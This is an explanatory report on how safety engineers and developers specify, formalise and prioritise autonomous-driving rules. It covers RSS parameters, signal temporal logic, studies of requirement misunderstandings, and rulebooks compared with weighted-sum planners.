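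The rear car can't know exactly how hard the front car can brake. A higher value of B covers more cases but requires longer gaps. If B were infinite, the agent would treat every car ahead as stationary and keep 117 metres away in the first example. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues say this would prevent a normal flow of traffic, and they want regulation to set reasonable values. Hasuo says these values depend on factors such as traffic laws, regional customs and vehicle specifications. He also quotes an example with a response time of 0.3 seconds and rear-car braking of 4 m/s², which gives a gap of about 50 metres at 25 m/s.

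Developers sometimes choose the values themselves. *SafeCast* (2025), which presents a model for predicting vehicle movements, uses a response time of 0.8 seconds on highways. The model infers limits on acceleration and braking from vehicles' past movements, partly to avoid being too conservative. This could make the values more realistic, but drivers rarely brake as hard as they can. If the recordings suggested that the car ahead would brake at no more than 5 m/s², the first worked example would require a gap of 55 metres instead of 78. That gap would be too short if the car then braked at 8 m/s².

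The meaning of a parameter can change from one document to another. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues define b as the minimum rate at which the rear car will brake, while Hasuo describes it as the maximum comfortable braking rate. Comfort depends on the passengers, but the braking a car can guarantee depends on its tyres, load and the road surface. *Critical concrete scenario generation using scenario-based falsification* (2022) gives the same formula but defines a as the acceleration of the front car. A developer who relied on that definition would collect data about the front car when the formula uses the rear car's acceleration.

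A shared specification should state the meaning and value of every parameter and the reason for choosing it. If the values are in a configuration file that only developers open, the safety engineers haven't really approved the rule.

Choosing a different model of the other driver can matter even more than changing the numbers. *Towards Data-Driven Synthesis of Autonomous Vehicle Safety Concepts* (Leung, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2021) compares RSS with several alternatives and says there is no universal agreement on how to select the assumptions. One alternative assumes that both cars keep their current speed and steering, so it would count two cars at 25 m/s in the same lane as safe with almost no gap. Another assumes that the other driver does everything physically possible to cause a collision. The paper also argues that fog and ice should affect how safety is measured and what the car may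 do. RSS can account for a slippery road only if someone supplies different braking values.

### The rule in signal temporal logic

Signal temporal logic (STL) is a formal language for conditions on measured quantities over time. If d is the actual gap, the following-distance rule is:

G (d ≥ D)

G means "always". At each moment, the program recalculates D from the two cars' speeds and compares it with d. The car's planner can also treat STL rules as constraints when it calculates a path. Hawasly, Sadeghi and colleagues (2022) describe such a planner at the British company Five in *Perspectives on the System-level Design of a Safe Autonomous Driving Stack*.

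STL also defines robustness, which measures the margin by which a drive met or broke a rule. For this rule, robustness is the smallest value of d − D during the drive. It is positive if the agent complied throughout and negative if the agent broke the rule at least once.

Suppose the agent follows another car for the whole drive with both at 25 m/s and a steady gap of 60 metres. Its robustness depends on the threshold:

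| Threshold | Required gap | Robustness |
|---|---|---|
| RSS with 1 s response and own braking of 4 m/s² | 78 m | −18 m |
| Two-second rule | 50 m | +10 m |
| RSS with 0.5 s response and own braking of 6 m/s² | 30 m | +30 m |

The same drive is a serious violation under one set of parameters and has 30 metres to spare under another.

Developers can use robustness as a graded score, while safety engineers can read its sign as a pass or fail. Both groups can also use it to allow for sensor error. If the measured gap could be wrong by two metres, they can require a robustness of at least two.

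However, robustness only reflects the worst moment. An agent that is 18 metres too close for a tenth of a second gets the same score as one that is that close for an hour, which is another reason to record how long each violation lasts. If the specification also includes a speed limit, the combined robustness is the smaller of a margin in metres and a margin in metres per second, so the team has to put the two on a common scale.

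STL can express a grace period for cut-ins. With a fixed limit of 50 metres, the rule could be:

G (d < 50 → F[0,8] (d ≥ 50))

F[0,8] means "at some time in the next eight seconds". The whole formula means that whenever the gap is below 50 metres, it must return to at least 50 within eight seconds. To calculate its robustness, a program finds the best margin in the eight seconds after each moment and then takes the smallest of these margins.

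Suppose a car cuts in and reduces a 60-metre gap to 40 metres, and the agent then widens the gap by two metres per second until it is back at 60. Under the simple "always" rule, the robustness is −10. Under the rule with a grace period, it is +6, because the gap reaches 56 metres within eight seconds.

But this version would let an agent tailgate for seven seconds, drop back to 50 metres for a moment and then close up again without breaking the rule. The exception should apply only after a cut-in, so the rule also needs to define a cut-in.

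### Keeping a record of the reasons

A formula such as G (d ≥ D) does not show how the team arrived at it. Some researchers translate traffic law directly into formal logic, and Salem, Nolte and colleagues criticise them for not stating the assumptions behind each translation. If an assumption turns out to be false, a safety engineer will have trouble finding the rules that depend on it.

*An Ontology-based Approach Toward Traceable Behavior Specifications in Automated Driving* (Salem, Nolte and colleagues, 2024) proposes a way to keep that record. An ontology is a formal vocabulary of things and the relations between them, which software can use to draw conclusions. The method uses one ontology for the road environment, including lanes, signs and pedestrians, and another for legal sources, legally relevant facts and the manoeuvres available to the car. Rules link the two, so an engineer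 can trace a manoeuvre back to the law and assumptions behind it.

Salem and colleagues use the example of section 26 of the German Road Traffic Regulation, which requires drivers to give way to pedestrians who foreseeably intend to use a pedestrian crossing. They first ask the legal question of what the driver must do, then define the relevant terms, apply them to a particular scene and record the answer. An official guideline helps define "pedestrian crossing" by specifying the road markings and the sign. It is less clear when a pedestrian has a "foreseeable" intention to cross, so they assume that anyone near the crossing has one.

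They encode the result as a chain of rules:

1. If the markings and the sign are present and the car is near them, there is a valid pedestrian crossing.
2. If there is a valid crossing and a pedestrian is near it, the pedestrian intends to cross.
3. If the pedestrian intends to cross, the car must stop.

This worked for a pedestrian who stepped directly onto the crossing. In a second scenario, the pedestrian crossed the road between the car and the crossing. The software did not classify the pedestrian as near the crossing, so it inferred that the car should continue at its desired speed, and the car would have hit the pedestrian. The rules were logically consistent, so passing a consistency check does not show that rules are safe.

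Because the assumption about the pedestrian's position was written down, Salem and colleagues could identify and change it. They removed the requirement for an exact location, citing German court decisions that support a broader reading. The car now stops for every pedestrian on the sidewalk close to a crossing, including those who don't want to cross. The next improvement would be to include the pedestrian's posture, which would require more rules and assumptions.

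The method is still at an early stage. Salem and colleagues tried it on only two scenarios and a small part of German traffic law, and leave larger-scale use to future research. Engineers have to enter each scene by hand, and the software can't detect all their mistakes. Legal experts still have to judge whether the resulting behaviour is legal. The example also contains no numerical parameters, so the method has yet to deal with a rule like the 78-metre gap. Salem and colleagues suggest combining it with temporal logic, which seems sensible because STL could handle the distances and times while the ontology records the reasons for them.

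### Where translation fails

Traffic law is often deliberately vague. Salem and colleagues explain that undefined legal terms keep the law flexible, though they also create legal uncertainty. A program needs a more definite rule. Hawasly and colleagues give the example of Rule 163 of the UK Highway Code, under which an overtaking driver should move back to the left "as soon as you can but do not cut in". An engineer could define cutting in as leaving less than a certain gap in front of the other car, but a court might not accept that figure in heavy traffic or heavy rain. The specification should therefore label the figure as one interpretation of the law.

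Other rules depend on things that sensors can't measure. The Highway Code also tells drivers not to pull out in a way that causes another driver to slow down. Radar can detect that the other car slowed, but not why. In a simulator, a tester could run the scene again without the agent and see whether the other car still slowed. The team can't rerun the scene on a real road, so it would need a substitute, such as a minimum gap when pulling out.

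The RSS formula has a similar problem. The car can measure the gap and both speeds, but it has to assume how hard the front car might brake. Its measurements can also be wrong. In the first worked example, overestimating the front car's speed by 1 m/s shortens the required gap by about three metres, on top of any error in the measured gap.

Exceptions are easy to miss because a rule seems complete without them. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues begin with the common-sense idea that a driver who hits another car from behind is responsible. They then describe two cars driving slowly up a hill when the front one rolls backwards and hits the other. The rear driver would be responsible under the simple rule, even though the front car caused the collision. RSS therefore has a separate definition for cars moving towards each other.

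Hawasly and colleagues note that traffic rules often have exceptions, and that some conflict depending on the context. Conflicting rules also need an order of priority. Leung and colleagues give the example of a blocked road, where a car might reasonably cross briefly into the oncoming lane. Heinzmann and colleagues describe no such exception to their lane constraint, and an agent that obeyed the constraint could wait behind the obstruction indefinitely. An exception for "any obstacle" would be too broad, because it would let an agent enter the oncoming lane to pass a cyclist on a blind bend.

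## How well the two groups understand the same rule

A safety engineer and an AI developer who have both approved the formula G (d ≥ D) may still expect different behaviour from the car, even though a program will check the formula the same way every time. The closest evidence comes from interviews with people who build perception systems, a trial in which two companies formalised the same traffic laws, and an experiment on whether people can tell what a formula allows.

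### Requirements that lose their meaning between jobs

For *Requirements Engineering for Automotive Perception Systems*, Habibullah, Heyn and colleagues (2023) interviewed 19 people at five companies about requirements for perception, the part of a driving system that detects and locates other road users. They held seven interview sessions, most with groups, between December 2021 and April 2022. The participants included product owners, system architects, machine-learning engineers, data scientists and one system safety engineer.

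Ninety per cent of the participants talked about breaking down requirements for the whole vehicle into requirements for its parts. One of them could work out roughly how accurate the system had to be, but not how precisely people should label the training data. That depends on how the software works, so the developers had to decide it. This participant said that with so many translations, "it is easy for things to get lost somewhere".

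Suppose the following-distance rule requires the vehicle to measure the gap to within a metre. If annotators habitually mark the back of a lorry half a metre too far forward, the trained model may overestimate gaps by half a metre, and the safety engineer who approved the rule would have no reason to know. Another participant said that annotators get confused about which lane a vehicle is in during a lane change. This confusion affects the rule more, because the lane determines which vehicle counts as the one ahead.

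The participants also disagreed about what requirements are for. One described starting with a goal, such as no more than one collision in a billion hours, and breaking it into smaller and smaller pieces. Another said that this approach could never capture the behaviour of an autonomous vehicle, and that a team should start with rough requirements and learn through testing how the car ought to behave. If these two shared a specification, the first would probably treat it as a standard for the agent to meet, and the second as a draft to revise after testing.

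Habibullah and colleagues attribute the gap partly to training, because data scientists without a software background often build the learned components. Heyn, Habibullah and colleagues (2023), in *Automotive Perception Software Development*, analysed other parts of the same interviews and found that labelling was inconsistent and lacked guidelines. These findings fit that explanation but aren't independent evidence for it.

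Sometimes a requirement contains a word that nobody has defined. In *An investigation of challenges encountered when specifying training data and runtime monitors*, Heyn, Knauss and colleagues (2023) interviewed ten people for 60 to 90 minutes each. The interviewees included function developers, a data scientist, a requirements engineer, a functional safety manager and two academics who had worked in industry. The companies were in the car, telecommunications and industrial camera industries.

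A function developer mentioned a requirement to collect data in varying weather and asked what that meant. Another interviewee wanted to know how much of the data should show darkness, rain or snow. A dataset with 1% rain and one with 30% rain would both match an ODD that lists rain, though a safety engineer might think the list was specific enough.

Interviewees had similar trouble with the term "confidence" when specifying runtime monitors, which check a learned model while the system is in use. One who worked on development and testing asked which confidence score would ensure that the model had classified something correctly. The functional safety manager agreed that confidence was important, then asked, "But what can actually go wrong here?" Neither could turn the term into a limit for a monitor to check.

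Some gaps in understanding have commercial causes. The same development and testing interviewee said that a model was a black box because its supplier didn't want to reveal all the details. Rewriting the requirement as a formula wouldn't reveal them. Five interviewees also said that their companies' safety standards had no suitable guidance on developing machine-learning models. They said this before ISO published its document on AI in road vehicles in 2024.

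Even a rule that everyone understands can go out of date. Saeeda and Abraham (2026), in *Requirements Debt in AI-Enabled Perception Systems Development*, interviewed 13 practitioners and three researchers between March and June 2025. By "requirements debt" they mean the build-up of incomplete, ambiguous, inconsistent or outdated requirements, which cause extra work later. They describe several ways this happens:

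- Semantic drift: developers retrain a model, and the written requirements no longer match what it does.
- Validation backlog: new versions arrive faster than testers can check them.
- Assurance lag: the hazard analysis and safety evidence still describe an older version.

A machine-learning engineer in this study said the main requirement was that any regression be justified by an improvement elsewhere, possibly a more important one. This is a sensible way to choose between two models. But if the new model brakes needlessly half as often and follows slightly too closely on wet roads, the developer may count it as progress, while the safety engineer has a safety case containing a claim that is no longer true.

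Saeeda and Abraham's evidence is weaker than their list of debts suggests. Many of the remarks they quote are about technology trends, and they make the link to requirements debt themselves. For instance, they support a point about outdated verification with a remark that computing will move from binary to quantum. They also report interviewing people from 13 companies, but their table of interviewees lists only 11.

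All three sets of interviews came from researchers at Chalmers University of Technology and the University of Gothenburg, who recruited largely through Swedish industry and their own contacts. Of the 45 interviewees, some of whom may have taken part more than once, only three had a safety role or specialism: the system safety engineer, the functional safety manager and an academic who worked on functional safety. That is too few to compare safety engineers with developers. The researchers also relied on people's accounts of their work and never gave two colleagues the same rule to interpret. The interviews make it very plausible that requirements lose meaning as they pass from one job to another, but they can't show how often this happens or whether a formal rule would prevent it.

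### Two companies formalise the same two laws

Motional operates an autonomous vehicle service in Nevada, and Kontrol makes software that checks vehicles against traffic rules. A team from each company independently turned the same two Nevada traffic laws into formal rules. Both teams used a template with three parts: the purpose and source of the rule, the conditions under which it applies, and a logical statement for determining whether the vehicle broke it.

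They chose one law that calls for judgement and one that looks precise. The first requires drivers to yield at intersections. The second requires drivers to signal continuously for at least the last 100 feet (30 metres) before turning in a business or residential district, and at least the last 300 feet (91 metres) elsewhere.

The teams used similar mathematics for distances and times, but they disagreed about what the law required. Motional's team tried to capture the intention behind the law as well as its wording, which led to broader and stricter rules. Kontrol's team kept as close to the text as possible and assumed that other laws covered anything it left out. The signalling law gives no maximum distance, so Kontrol's rule had none, while Motional's team added one from other sources. A car that left its indicator on for two kilometres before turning would comply with Kontrol's rule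 and presumably break Motional's.

Their plans for using the rules also mattered. Kontrol mainly wanted to check vehicles while they were driving, so its team had to consider computing speed and what information would be available then. A car travelling at 25 m/s takes about 3.7 seconds to cover 91 metres, so a runtime checker that stored only the last two seconds of driving couldn't check whether the car had signalled for long enough. A program that examined the whole recording afterwards could.

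Even the law that looked precise had several gaps. It applies when a driver turns "from a direct course", which literally includes following a bend. A car that has just entered a short street may have less than 30 metres before its next turn, so it can't comply. Another Nevada law allows drivers to travel no more than 200 feet (61 metres) in a centre turn lane before turning left. If they must do the 300 feet of signalling within that lane, they can't obey both laws.

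Yielding was harder because the law doesn't define it. The teams had to decide which vehicle must yield and which part of the road both vehicles need. Read strictly, that part is the whole intersection, so the yielding car must wait until the other has left it. A more lenient reading includes only the area where their paths cross. A program may also have to predict where the other car will go, and many companies have their own methods for this. Two companies could therefore use the same formula and still disagree about whether a car had yielded.

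Two teams ran this small trial and reported on their own work. They listed the sources of disagreement instead of comparing their formulas in detail, and they didn't say how often the two sets of rules would give different results on the same drives. The trial also didn't compare safety engineers with AI developers. But both teams knew how to formalise traffic rules, so unfamiliarity with logic can't explain their differences. Two people can agree on every symbol in a rule and still disagree about which questions are left to other rules and what information the rule's checker will have, so a shared specification should record both.

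### Can people tell what a formula allows?

In *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) tested whether people can work out the consequences of a rule someone else has written. Researchers often describe formal specifications as easy for humans to interpret. Siu, Leahy and Mann found 25 papers that made such claims, none of which had tested them on anyone but its own authors.

Their experiment had 62 participants. Some were volunteers from the general public, and others came from research groups in formal methods, the field that uses logic to specify and verify systems. Participants rated their own familiarity with formal methods. After the researchers lowered some of these ratings, 13 participants counted as familiar with the field and 49 did not. Everyone first received an explanation of the notation, along with practice questions and feedback. Participants earned money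 for each correct answer.

The task was based on a game of capture the flag on a grid. The blue team had to reach a flag and bring it home without running into the red team, whose players didn't move. Participants saw the starting positions and an STL specification for blue's movements, and chose one of three answers:

- Every plan that satisfies the specification wins the game.
- No plan can satisfy the specification.
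- Some plans satisfy the specification but let blue lose.

Each participant judged 30 cases drawn at random from a set of 60. The specifications appeared in three formats: the raw formula, a decision tree, and a translation of the symbols into English, with each condition on its own line and indentation to show which conditions belonged together.

On average, participants answered 13.6 of the 30 questions correctly, or 45%, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Random guessing would give about 33%. Half of the specifications were valid, so someone who always answered "every plan wins" would have scored about 50%.

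Participants leaned towards approval. More often than not, they were right about valid specifications but wrong about those that allowed blue to lose. Siu and colleagues suggest that people may have stopped looking once they found one winning plan, when they needed to consider every plan the rule allowed.

Familiarity with formal methods was only weakly associated with higher scores (a correlation of 0.28), and scores varied considerably within the familiar group. Participants in this group were very confident, and about equally so whether they were right or wrong. The less familiar participants were slightly more confident when they were right, but the difference was too small to be of practical use.

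The format made no significant difference to accuracy, even though participants tended to prefer the English text. The length and nesting of the formulas had no significant effect either, but all of them were fairly short (17 to 49 symbols), so the experiment provides little evidence about a long specification for city driving.

### Asking a safety engineer to approve a formula

Siu and colleagues don't claim that their figures predict how well professionals would check a real robot. The participants were new to the game, the stakes were low, and most of them weren't engineers. Safety engineers also look for ways systems can fail as part of their job. Siu and colleagues think training in auditing or quality assurance might help more with this task than training in writing formulas, but they didn't test this.

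Still, the mistake participants made most readily is the dangerous one in safety work. An engineer who reads the rule with an eight-second grace period will probably picture another car cutting in and the agent dropping back in time. The formula allows this drive, so the formula looks right. But checking that a good drive complies won't reveal that the rule also allows repeated tailgating. To find that loophole, the engineer has to look for a bad drive that complies.

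A safety engineer's signature on a formula is therefore weak evidence that the engineer knows what it permits, even if they have studied logic and feel sure. A team would learn more by asking the engineer to describe a dangerous drive that the formula allows, or to predict whether several drives satisfy the formula before a program checks them. If the predictions are wrong, either the formula or the engineer's understanding of it needs correcting, which is much easier before training than afterwards.

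More training in logic may not be enough. Siu and colleagues cite earlier research on Z, another formal specification language, which found that years of experience predicted accurate interpretation better than the type of training did. Short courses helped people read specifications but not interpret them correctly. An afternoon workshop on STL could have the same result.

### Rewording, examples and choices

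The most obvious remedy is structured English, which keeps the logic of a formula but replaces its symbols with words in a regular layout. The cut-in rule might become "At all times, if the gap is below 50 metres, then at some time in the next 8 seconds the gap is at least 50 metres." This sentence has the same loophole as the formula, and it's just as easy to miss. Siu and colleagues' text format was a version of structured English, and it didn't make people significantly more accurate. A better layout might, but the test suggests that unfamiliar symbols are only part of the difficulty.

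Asking people to judge single examples looks more promising. Siu and colleagues reanalysed data from an earlier experiment on linear temporal logic (LTL), a related language that describes the order of events. Participants in that experiment decided whether one sequence of events satisfied a formula, and they did better than the people who had to consider every possible plan. The comparison isn't fair, because the LTL participants had already studied or worked with the language and had only two answers to choose from. But it makes sense that judging one drive is easier than judging all the drives a rule permits.

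*Temporal Logic Formalisation of ISO 34502 Critical Scenarios* (2024) describes how researchers used a tool called STL Debugger to formalise dangerous driving scenarios. The user writes a formula, uses examples from the tool to see where its meaning differs from what they intended, and revises it. The researchers found the tool helpful even though they had a background in logic. But they were checking their own formulas, so their experience doesn't show that a safety engineer could use the tool to find a fault in a developer's formula.

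There is some evidence that people without training can work with temporal logic if they have the right interface. In *Interactive Explanations for Reinforcement-Learning Agents* (2025), participants with no training in logic used a tool called ASQ-IT to write and interpret queries about an agent's behaviour among other cars. They did well overall, but some confused "behind" with "in front of". Someone who made that mistake with a following-distance rule could approve a limit on the wrong gap. Others didn't understand the constraints in a query and mostly ignored them. Finding a particular behaviour is also easier than deciding whether a rule excludes every dangerous one.

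For driving rules, the examples could be simulation replays. A team could show the safety engineer three: a cut-in with a prompt recovery, a cut-in with a slow recovery, and an agent that repeatedly tailgates for seven seconds. The engineer would label each one acceptable or unacceptable, and a program would check whether the labels match the formula's results. The engineer would presumably reject the third replay, even though it satisfies the formula. Siu and colleagues recommend showing specifications alongside example behaviour, but their experiment didn't include this. The method also depends on choosing replays that reveal such mismatches, since ten ordinary motorway drives would not reveal any.

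They also suggest asking people which of several specifications is valid, because people tend to approve a specification when they see only one. *Choose, Don't Label* (2026) gives this idea indirect support. It studied tools that ask questions to work out which program a user wants. The 18 computer science students who took part found multiple-choice questions with written descriptions clearer than questions about inputs and outputs, and the descriptions seem to have reduced mistakes. The tasks were all programming tasks and the participants were all programmers, so the study is only a reason to try the same approach with driving rules.

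### One sentence, two formulas

Engineers could avoid writing formulas by describing a rule in English and having software translate it into STL, but the software would then have to interpret the sentence. *Structural-Ambiguity-Aware Translation from Natural Language to Signal Temporal Logic* (Fushimi, Serizawa and colleagues, 2026) gives this instruction to a robot as an example: "Within 10 seconds, reach B or reach C while avoiding A."

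The phrase "while avoiding A" might apply only to reaching C, or to the whole task. If A, B and C stand for the robot being in each region, the two meanings are:

F[0,10] B ∨ (F[0,10] C ∧ G[0,10] ¬A)

F[0,10] (B ∨ C) ∧ G[0,10] ¬A

The symbols ∨, ∧ and ¬ mean "or", "and" and "not". A robot that drives through A and arrives at B after six seconds satisfies the first formula and breaks the second.

A safety engineer and a developer can interpret the same driving rule differently. Suppose a requirement reads, "Within eight seconds, change lanes or slow down while keeping a 30-metre gap." An agent closes to ten metres behind a lorry and then changes lanes. If the gap applies only to slowing down, the agent has not broken the rule. A developer could train it to do this while the safety engineer believes the rule forbids it.

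Fushimi and colleagues' software keeps both meanings. It uses a parser to work out a sentence's possible grammatical structures and keeps up to 40 of them. It turns each structure into a formula, merges the formulas it recognises as equivalent, and scores the rest. The researchers tried it on 12 sentences. It produced one formula for each of the seven unambiguous sentences, and for the five ambiguous ones it produced all 14 meanings that the researchers had identified by hand.

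The scores reflect how the parser ranks grammatical readings, not what the writer wanted or what would be safe. For the sentence about A, B and C, the software gave 68% to the looser meaning, in which the robot may drive through A on its way to B. In another example, the robot had to reach B and then C while avoiding A, and the meaning that required it to avoid A throughout got only 1%. A tool that kept only the top-scoring formula would have discarded the stricter rule both times.

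ChatGPT found 11 of the 14 meanings of the same five ambiguous sentences, but neither of the two meanings of the sentence about reaching B and then C. One of the formulas it produced instead required the robot to avoid A only from the moment it reached C, so the robot could drive through A on the way there. Someone skimming the formula could miss this error, because B, C, "avoid A" and all the right numbers are there. Fushimi and colleagues note that a different prompt might give different results.

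Their own method also has a narrow range. The sentences all concern reaching and avoiding places and state time limits. The software handles ambiguity in sentence structure, so it wouldn't help with a vague phrase such as "too closely". The evaluation compared formulas with other formulas and didn't involve users.

A language model can also explain its translation. *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (2026) describes prompting models for a brief explanation that links each part of a requirement to a part of the formula, and discusses a tool that draws an LTL formula as a timeline. Both are meant to let people who don't know temporal logic check the result. An explanation could help a reader notice a missing condition. But if the model has misread the requirement, it may give a convincing explanation of the wrong formula, and Siu and colleagues'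 participants were already too inclined to approve what they saw.

It would be safer to use translation software to generate the questions. Fushimi and colleagues propose showing the user the behaviour that each candidate formula would produce. For the lane-change rule, the team could replay the drive in which the agent closes to ten metres behind the lorry and ask the safety engineer whether it should count as a violation. The answer would determine which formula to use, without the engineer having to read either.

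## Deciding which rule gives way when rules conflict

A delivery van has stopped half on the kerb of a narrow two-way street, and a cyclist is standing beside it. A driving agent behind the van can wait, cross the lane line and pass with plenty of room, or squeeze past within its own lane. Its specification has four rules: don't collide with anything, stay at least 1.5 metres from cyclists, stay in lane, and make progress towards the destination, which is 200 metres further on. If nothing is coming the other way, the three drives break the rules by these amounts:

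| Drive | Collision (impact speed) | Cyclist clearance (metres short) | Lane (metres over the line) | Progress (metres short of destination) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0 | 0 | 0 | 200 |
| Cross the line | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Squeeze past | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Each of the three drives breaks exactly one rule, so a flat list of rules does not help choose between them. A program that rejects every violation would reject all three, and a program that counts violations would score them equally. The team has to decide which rule gives way. A survey of methods, *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (2025), describes this as choosing the lesser evil.

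### Scores and priorities

*Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (Censi, Slutsky et al., 2019) proposes writing such decisions down as a rulebook, which is a set of rules with an order of priority. Each rule is a function r that gives every possible drive x a violation score r(x) ≥ 0, where zero means full compliance and a higher score means a worse violation. A drive includes the movements of everyone else on the road.

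The score should reflect what the car ought to do once it can't obey the rule. Censi and colleagues give the example of a 45 km/h speed limit. If the score is 1 for any speeding and 0 otherwise, a car that has to exceed the limit can't improve its score by slowing down again. They suggest using the time spent above the limit, perhaps multiplied by the greatest excess, so ten seconds of speeding with a peak of 50 km/h, which is 5 km/h over, would score 50. For collisions with people, they suggest the kinetic energy transferred to their bodies. For following distance, the score could be the largest shortfall in the gap during the drive.

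A rulebook's order of priority is a pre-order. For any two rules, one ranks above the other, they rank equally, or they have no defined ranking. The order must also be consistent, so if clearance ranks above lane keeping and lane keeping ranks above progress, clearance must rank above progress.

Drive x is at least as good as drive y if, for every rule on which x scores worse, x scores better on some higher-ranked rule. When all the rules form a single ranked list, this works like alphabetical order. The program compares the drives on the top rule and moves to the next one only if they tie. It never rules out a drive completely, so it can still pick the least bad option even if every option ends in a crash.

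Censi and colleagues worked at nuTonomy, a self-driving company owned by Aptiv, and they say its cars used this method, with about 15 rules in the production code. They add in a footnote that their description doesn't necessarily represent the company's current or future products. Their statement is evidence that a company could build a driving system around a rulebook, but not that the cars were safe, because they give no crash or violation rates from the road.

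### The car that waits for ever

Suppose the team ranks the four rules in the order of the table, with collision at the top and progress at the bottom. All three drives tie on collision. Squeezing past has the worst score for clearance, so it comes last. On lane keeping, crossing the line scores worse than waiting, so it comes second. Waiting wins before the comparison reaches progress. Half a minute later, the scores and the result are the same. If the van has broken down, the car will stay there until someone tows the van away.

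The team could rank progress above lane keeping. The agent would then rank crossing the line first, waiting second and squeezing past third. But this change would apply everywhere, and under a strict ranking any gain in progress would justify any departure from the lane. For example, the agent could cut across the oncoming lane on an empty bend to save two metres.

A narrower fix is to add an exception to the lane rule. For instance, the lane score could be zero while the car passes something that has been stationary for ten seconds, provided the car's sensors can detect that the oncoming lane is clear for the whole manoeuvre. Crossing the line would then break no rule, and the original order could stay.

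Censi and colleagues use a separate rule for blockage, which scores 1 if an obstacle blocks the drive and 0 otherwise. They rank it above lane keeping and put path length at the bottom, so getting stuck matters much more than taking a slightly longer route. In the van example, the team could put blockage between clearance and lane keeping. The car would then cross the line when the road was clear and wait when it wasn't. Censi and colleagues rank blockage above clearance, but their example has no cyclist beside the obstacle. In the van example, that order would make the car squeeze past the cyclist rather than wait.

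A planner that doesn't look far enough ahead can be forced to break a rule even when its rules are well ordered. *Predictive Traffic Rule Compliance using Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a car overtaking a long truck on a two-lane road as it approaches a sign that restricts overtaking. The car complies with every rule within its planning horizon until it is near the sign, when it may have too little room either to finish overtaking or to move back safely, and can only choose which rule to break.

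### Why a weighted sum gives different answers

Developers often combine rules by multiplying each rule's score by a weight and adding the results. Suppose the penalty is 100 points per metre of missing clearance, 10 per metre over the line and 1 per metre short of the destination. The total penalty is then 200 points for waiting, 10 for crossing the line and 100 for squeezing past.

The car sensibly crosses the line, and the team didn't need to add an exception. But squeezing past also scores better than waiting, so if oncoming traffic prevents the car from crossing the line, it will pass half a metre from the cyclist. If the destination were only 80 metres away, it would wait, so the cyclist's safety depends on how far the passenger still has to go. If the team increased the clearance penalty to 1,000 points per metre, the same problem would remain on journeys with more than a kilometre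 left. A rulebook that ranks clearance above progress avoids this because no amount of progress can make up for the missing metre of clearance.

Weights can reproduce a strict ranking if the program records only whether the car broke each rule. *ScenicRules* (Chang, Beyazit and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for driving agents, gives each rule a weight of 2ᵐ, where m is the number of rules ranked below it. The four rules here get weights of 8, 4, 2 and 1. Each weight is larger than all the lower ones combined, so the drives keep the order they had in the original rulebook, with scores of 1 for waiting, 2 for crossing and 4 for squeezing past. However, missing the cyclist clearance by a centimetre counts as much as missing it by a metre.

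Planners still use weighted sums because they are fast. A strict ranking with four levels takes five optimisations per decision, one for each level and one for performance, while a weighted sum takes one. *Real-Time Rulebook-Aware Nonlinear MPC for Autonomous Driving with Priority-Biased Tiered Slacks* (Hajieghrary, Walter and colleagues, 2026) describes a planner that approximates a strict ranking with a weighted sum, built by a team mostly from Torc Robotics, a subsidiary of Daimler Truck. (MPC is model predictive control, which repeatedly plans a few seconds ahead and carries out only the first step.) The planner sorts nine families of rules into tiers for safety, regulation, comfort and efficiency, and gives each tier a much larger weight than the one below. The team acknowledges that a large enough gain in a lower tier can still outweigh a violation in a higher one.

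They tested the planner on 150 simulated scenarios built from Waymo's driving data. On average, it complied with 16 safety and traffic rules almost exactly as often as the recorded human drivers did. But its compliance with the speed limit and with two rules about staying on suitable road surfaces was two to three percentage points lower than theirs. The planner also logs how far it relaxed each rule in every cycle, so an engineer can see afterwards which rule gave way.

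This planner squares each violation before applying the weight, so small violations add very little penalty. Suppose a car gains 4 points for every metre it moves inside the cyclist's 1.5-metre zone. If it goes s metres inside and the weight is w, the total penalty is ws² − 4s, which is lowest when s = 2/w. The car goes 2 centimetres inside with a weight of 100 and 2 millimetres with a weight of 1,000, but no finite weight keeps it out altogether. Without the squaring, the total penalty is (w − 4)s, so any weight above 4 keeps the car out.

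A follow-up from Torc, *Weight Certificates for Convex Multi-Objective MPC* (Hajieghrary, Walter and colleagues, 2026), proves more general versions of both results for convex problems, a mathematically well-behaved class that real driving fits only approximately. For penalties that are not squared, it also gives a method for calculating weights that reproduce the strict ranking. The team applied this method to eleven types of driving scenario, and in nine of them the calculated weights were nearly equal across the tiers, whereas the team had been using a ratio of 100:10:1. In some situations the comfort tier needed a weight of at least 89, but the usual ratio gave it 10. A weight has to be large enough to cancel what the car could gain by breaking the rule, and a weight set far below that of the tier above can be too small to do so.

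No single set of weights worked at all the sampled moments of a simulated drive, and a typical set worked at one sampled moment but not the next. The team suggests monitoring the weights and switching to the slower level-by-level calculation when they stop working, but its monitor detected only some of these failures. A safety engineer therefore can't fix the order of priority by approving a table of weights.

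### Edits that keep earlier decisions

A rulebook is likely to have several editors. Censi and colleagues imagine a base rulebook that applies everywhere, with local rules added for each region. Aptiv's *Structured AI and Rulebooks* also describes rulebooks that vary between countries. If a safety engineer has confirmed that crossing the line is preferable to squeezing past the cyclist, a developer who later adds a rule about smooth steering shouldn't be able to reverse that ranking by accident.

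Censi and colleagues prove that three kinds of edit are safe in this sense:

- Priority refinement ranks two rules that the rulebook did not previously compare.
- Rule aggregation merges equally ranked rules into one, using a formula that rises when either score rises, such as a weighted sum with positive weights.
- Rule augmentation adds a new rule below all the existing ones.

After any of these edits, a drive that was strictly better than another is still strictly better. The smooth-steering rule, if added at the bottom, can only separate drives that tie on every rule above it, so it can't help the drive that squeezes past.

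None of the repairs to the van problem is one of the three safe kinds of edit. Swapping two priorities, adding an exception and inserting a blockage rule in the middle of the priority order all reverse the earlier result that waiting is preferred to crossing the line. The reversal is intended here, but somebody else may have relied on the old result. Software could sensibly accept the safe kinds of edit automatically and send all others to both the safety engineers and the developers for review.

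The proof covers edits made one after another. If one team ranks clearance above lane keeping while another, working on its own copy, ranks lane keeping above clearance, each edit is safe on its own. But a merged rulebook containing both edits would rank the two rules equally, and both teams' decisions would be lost.

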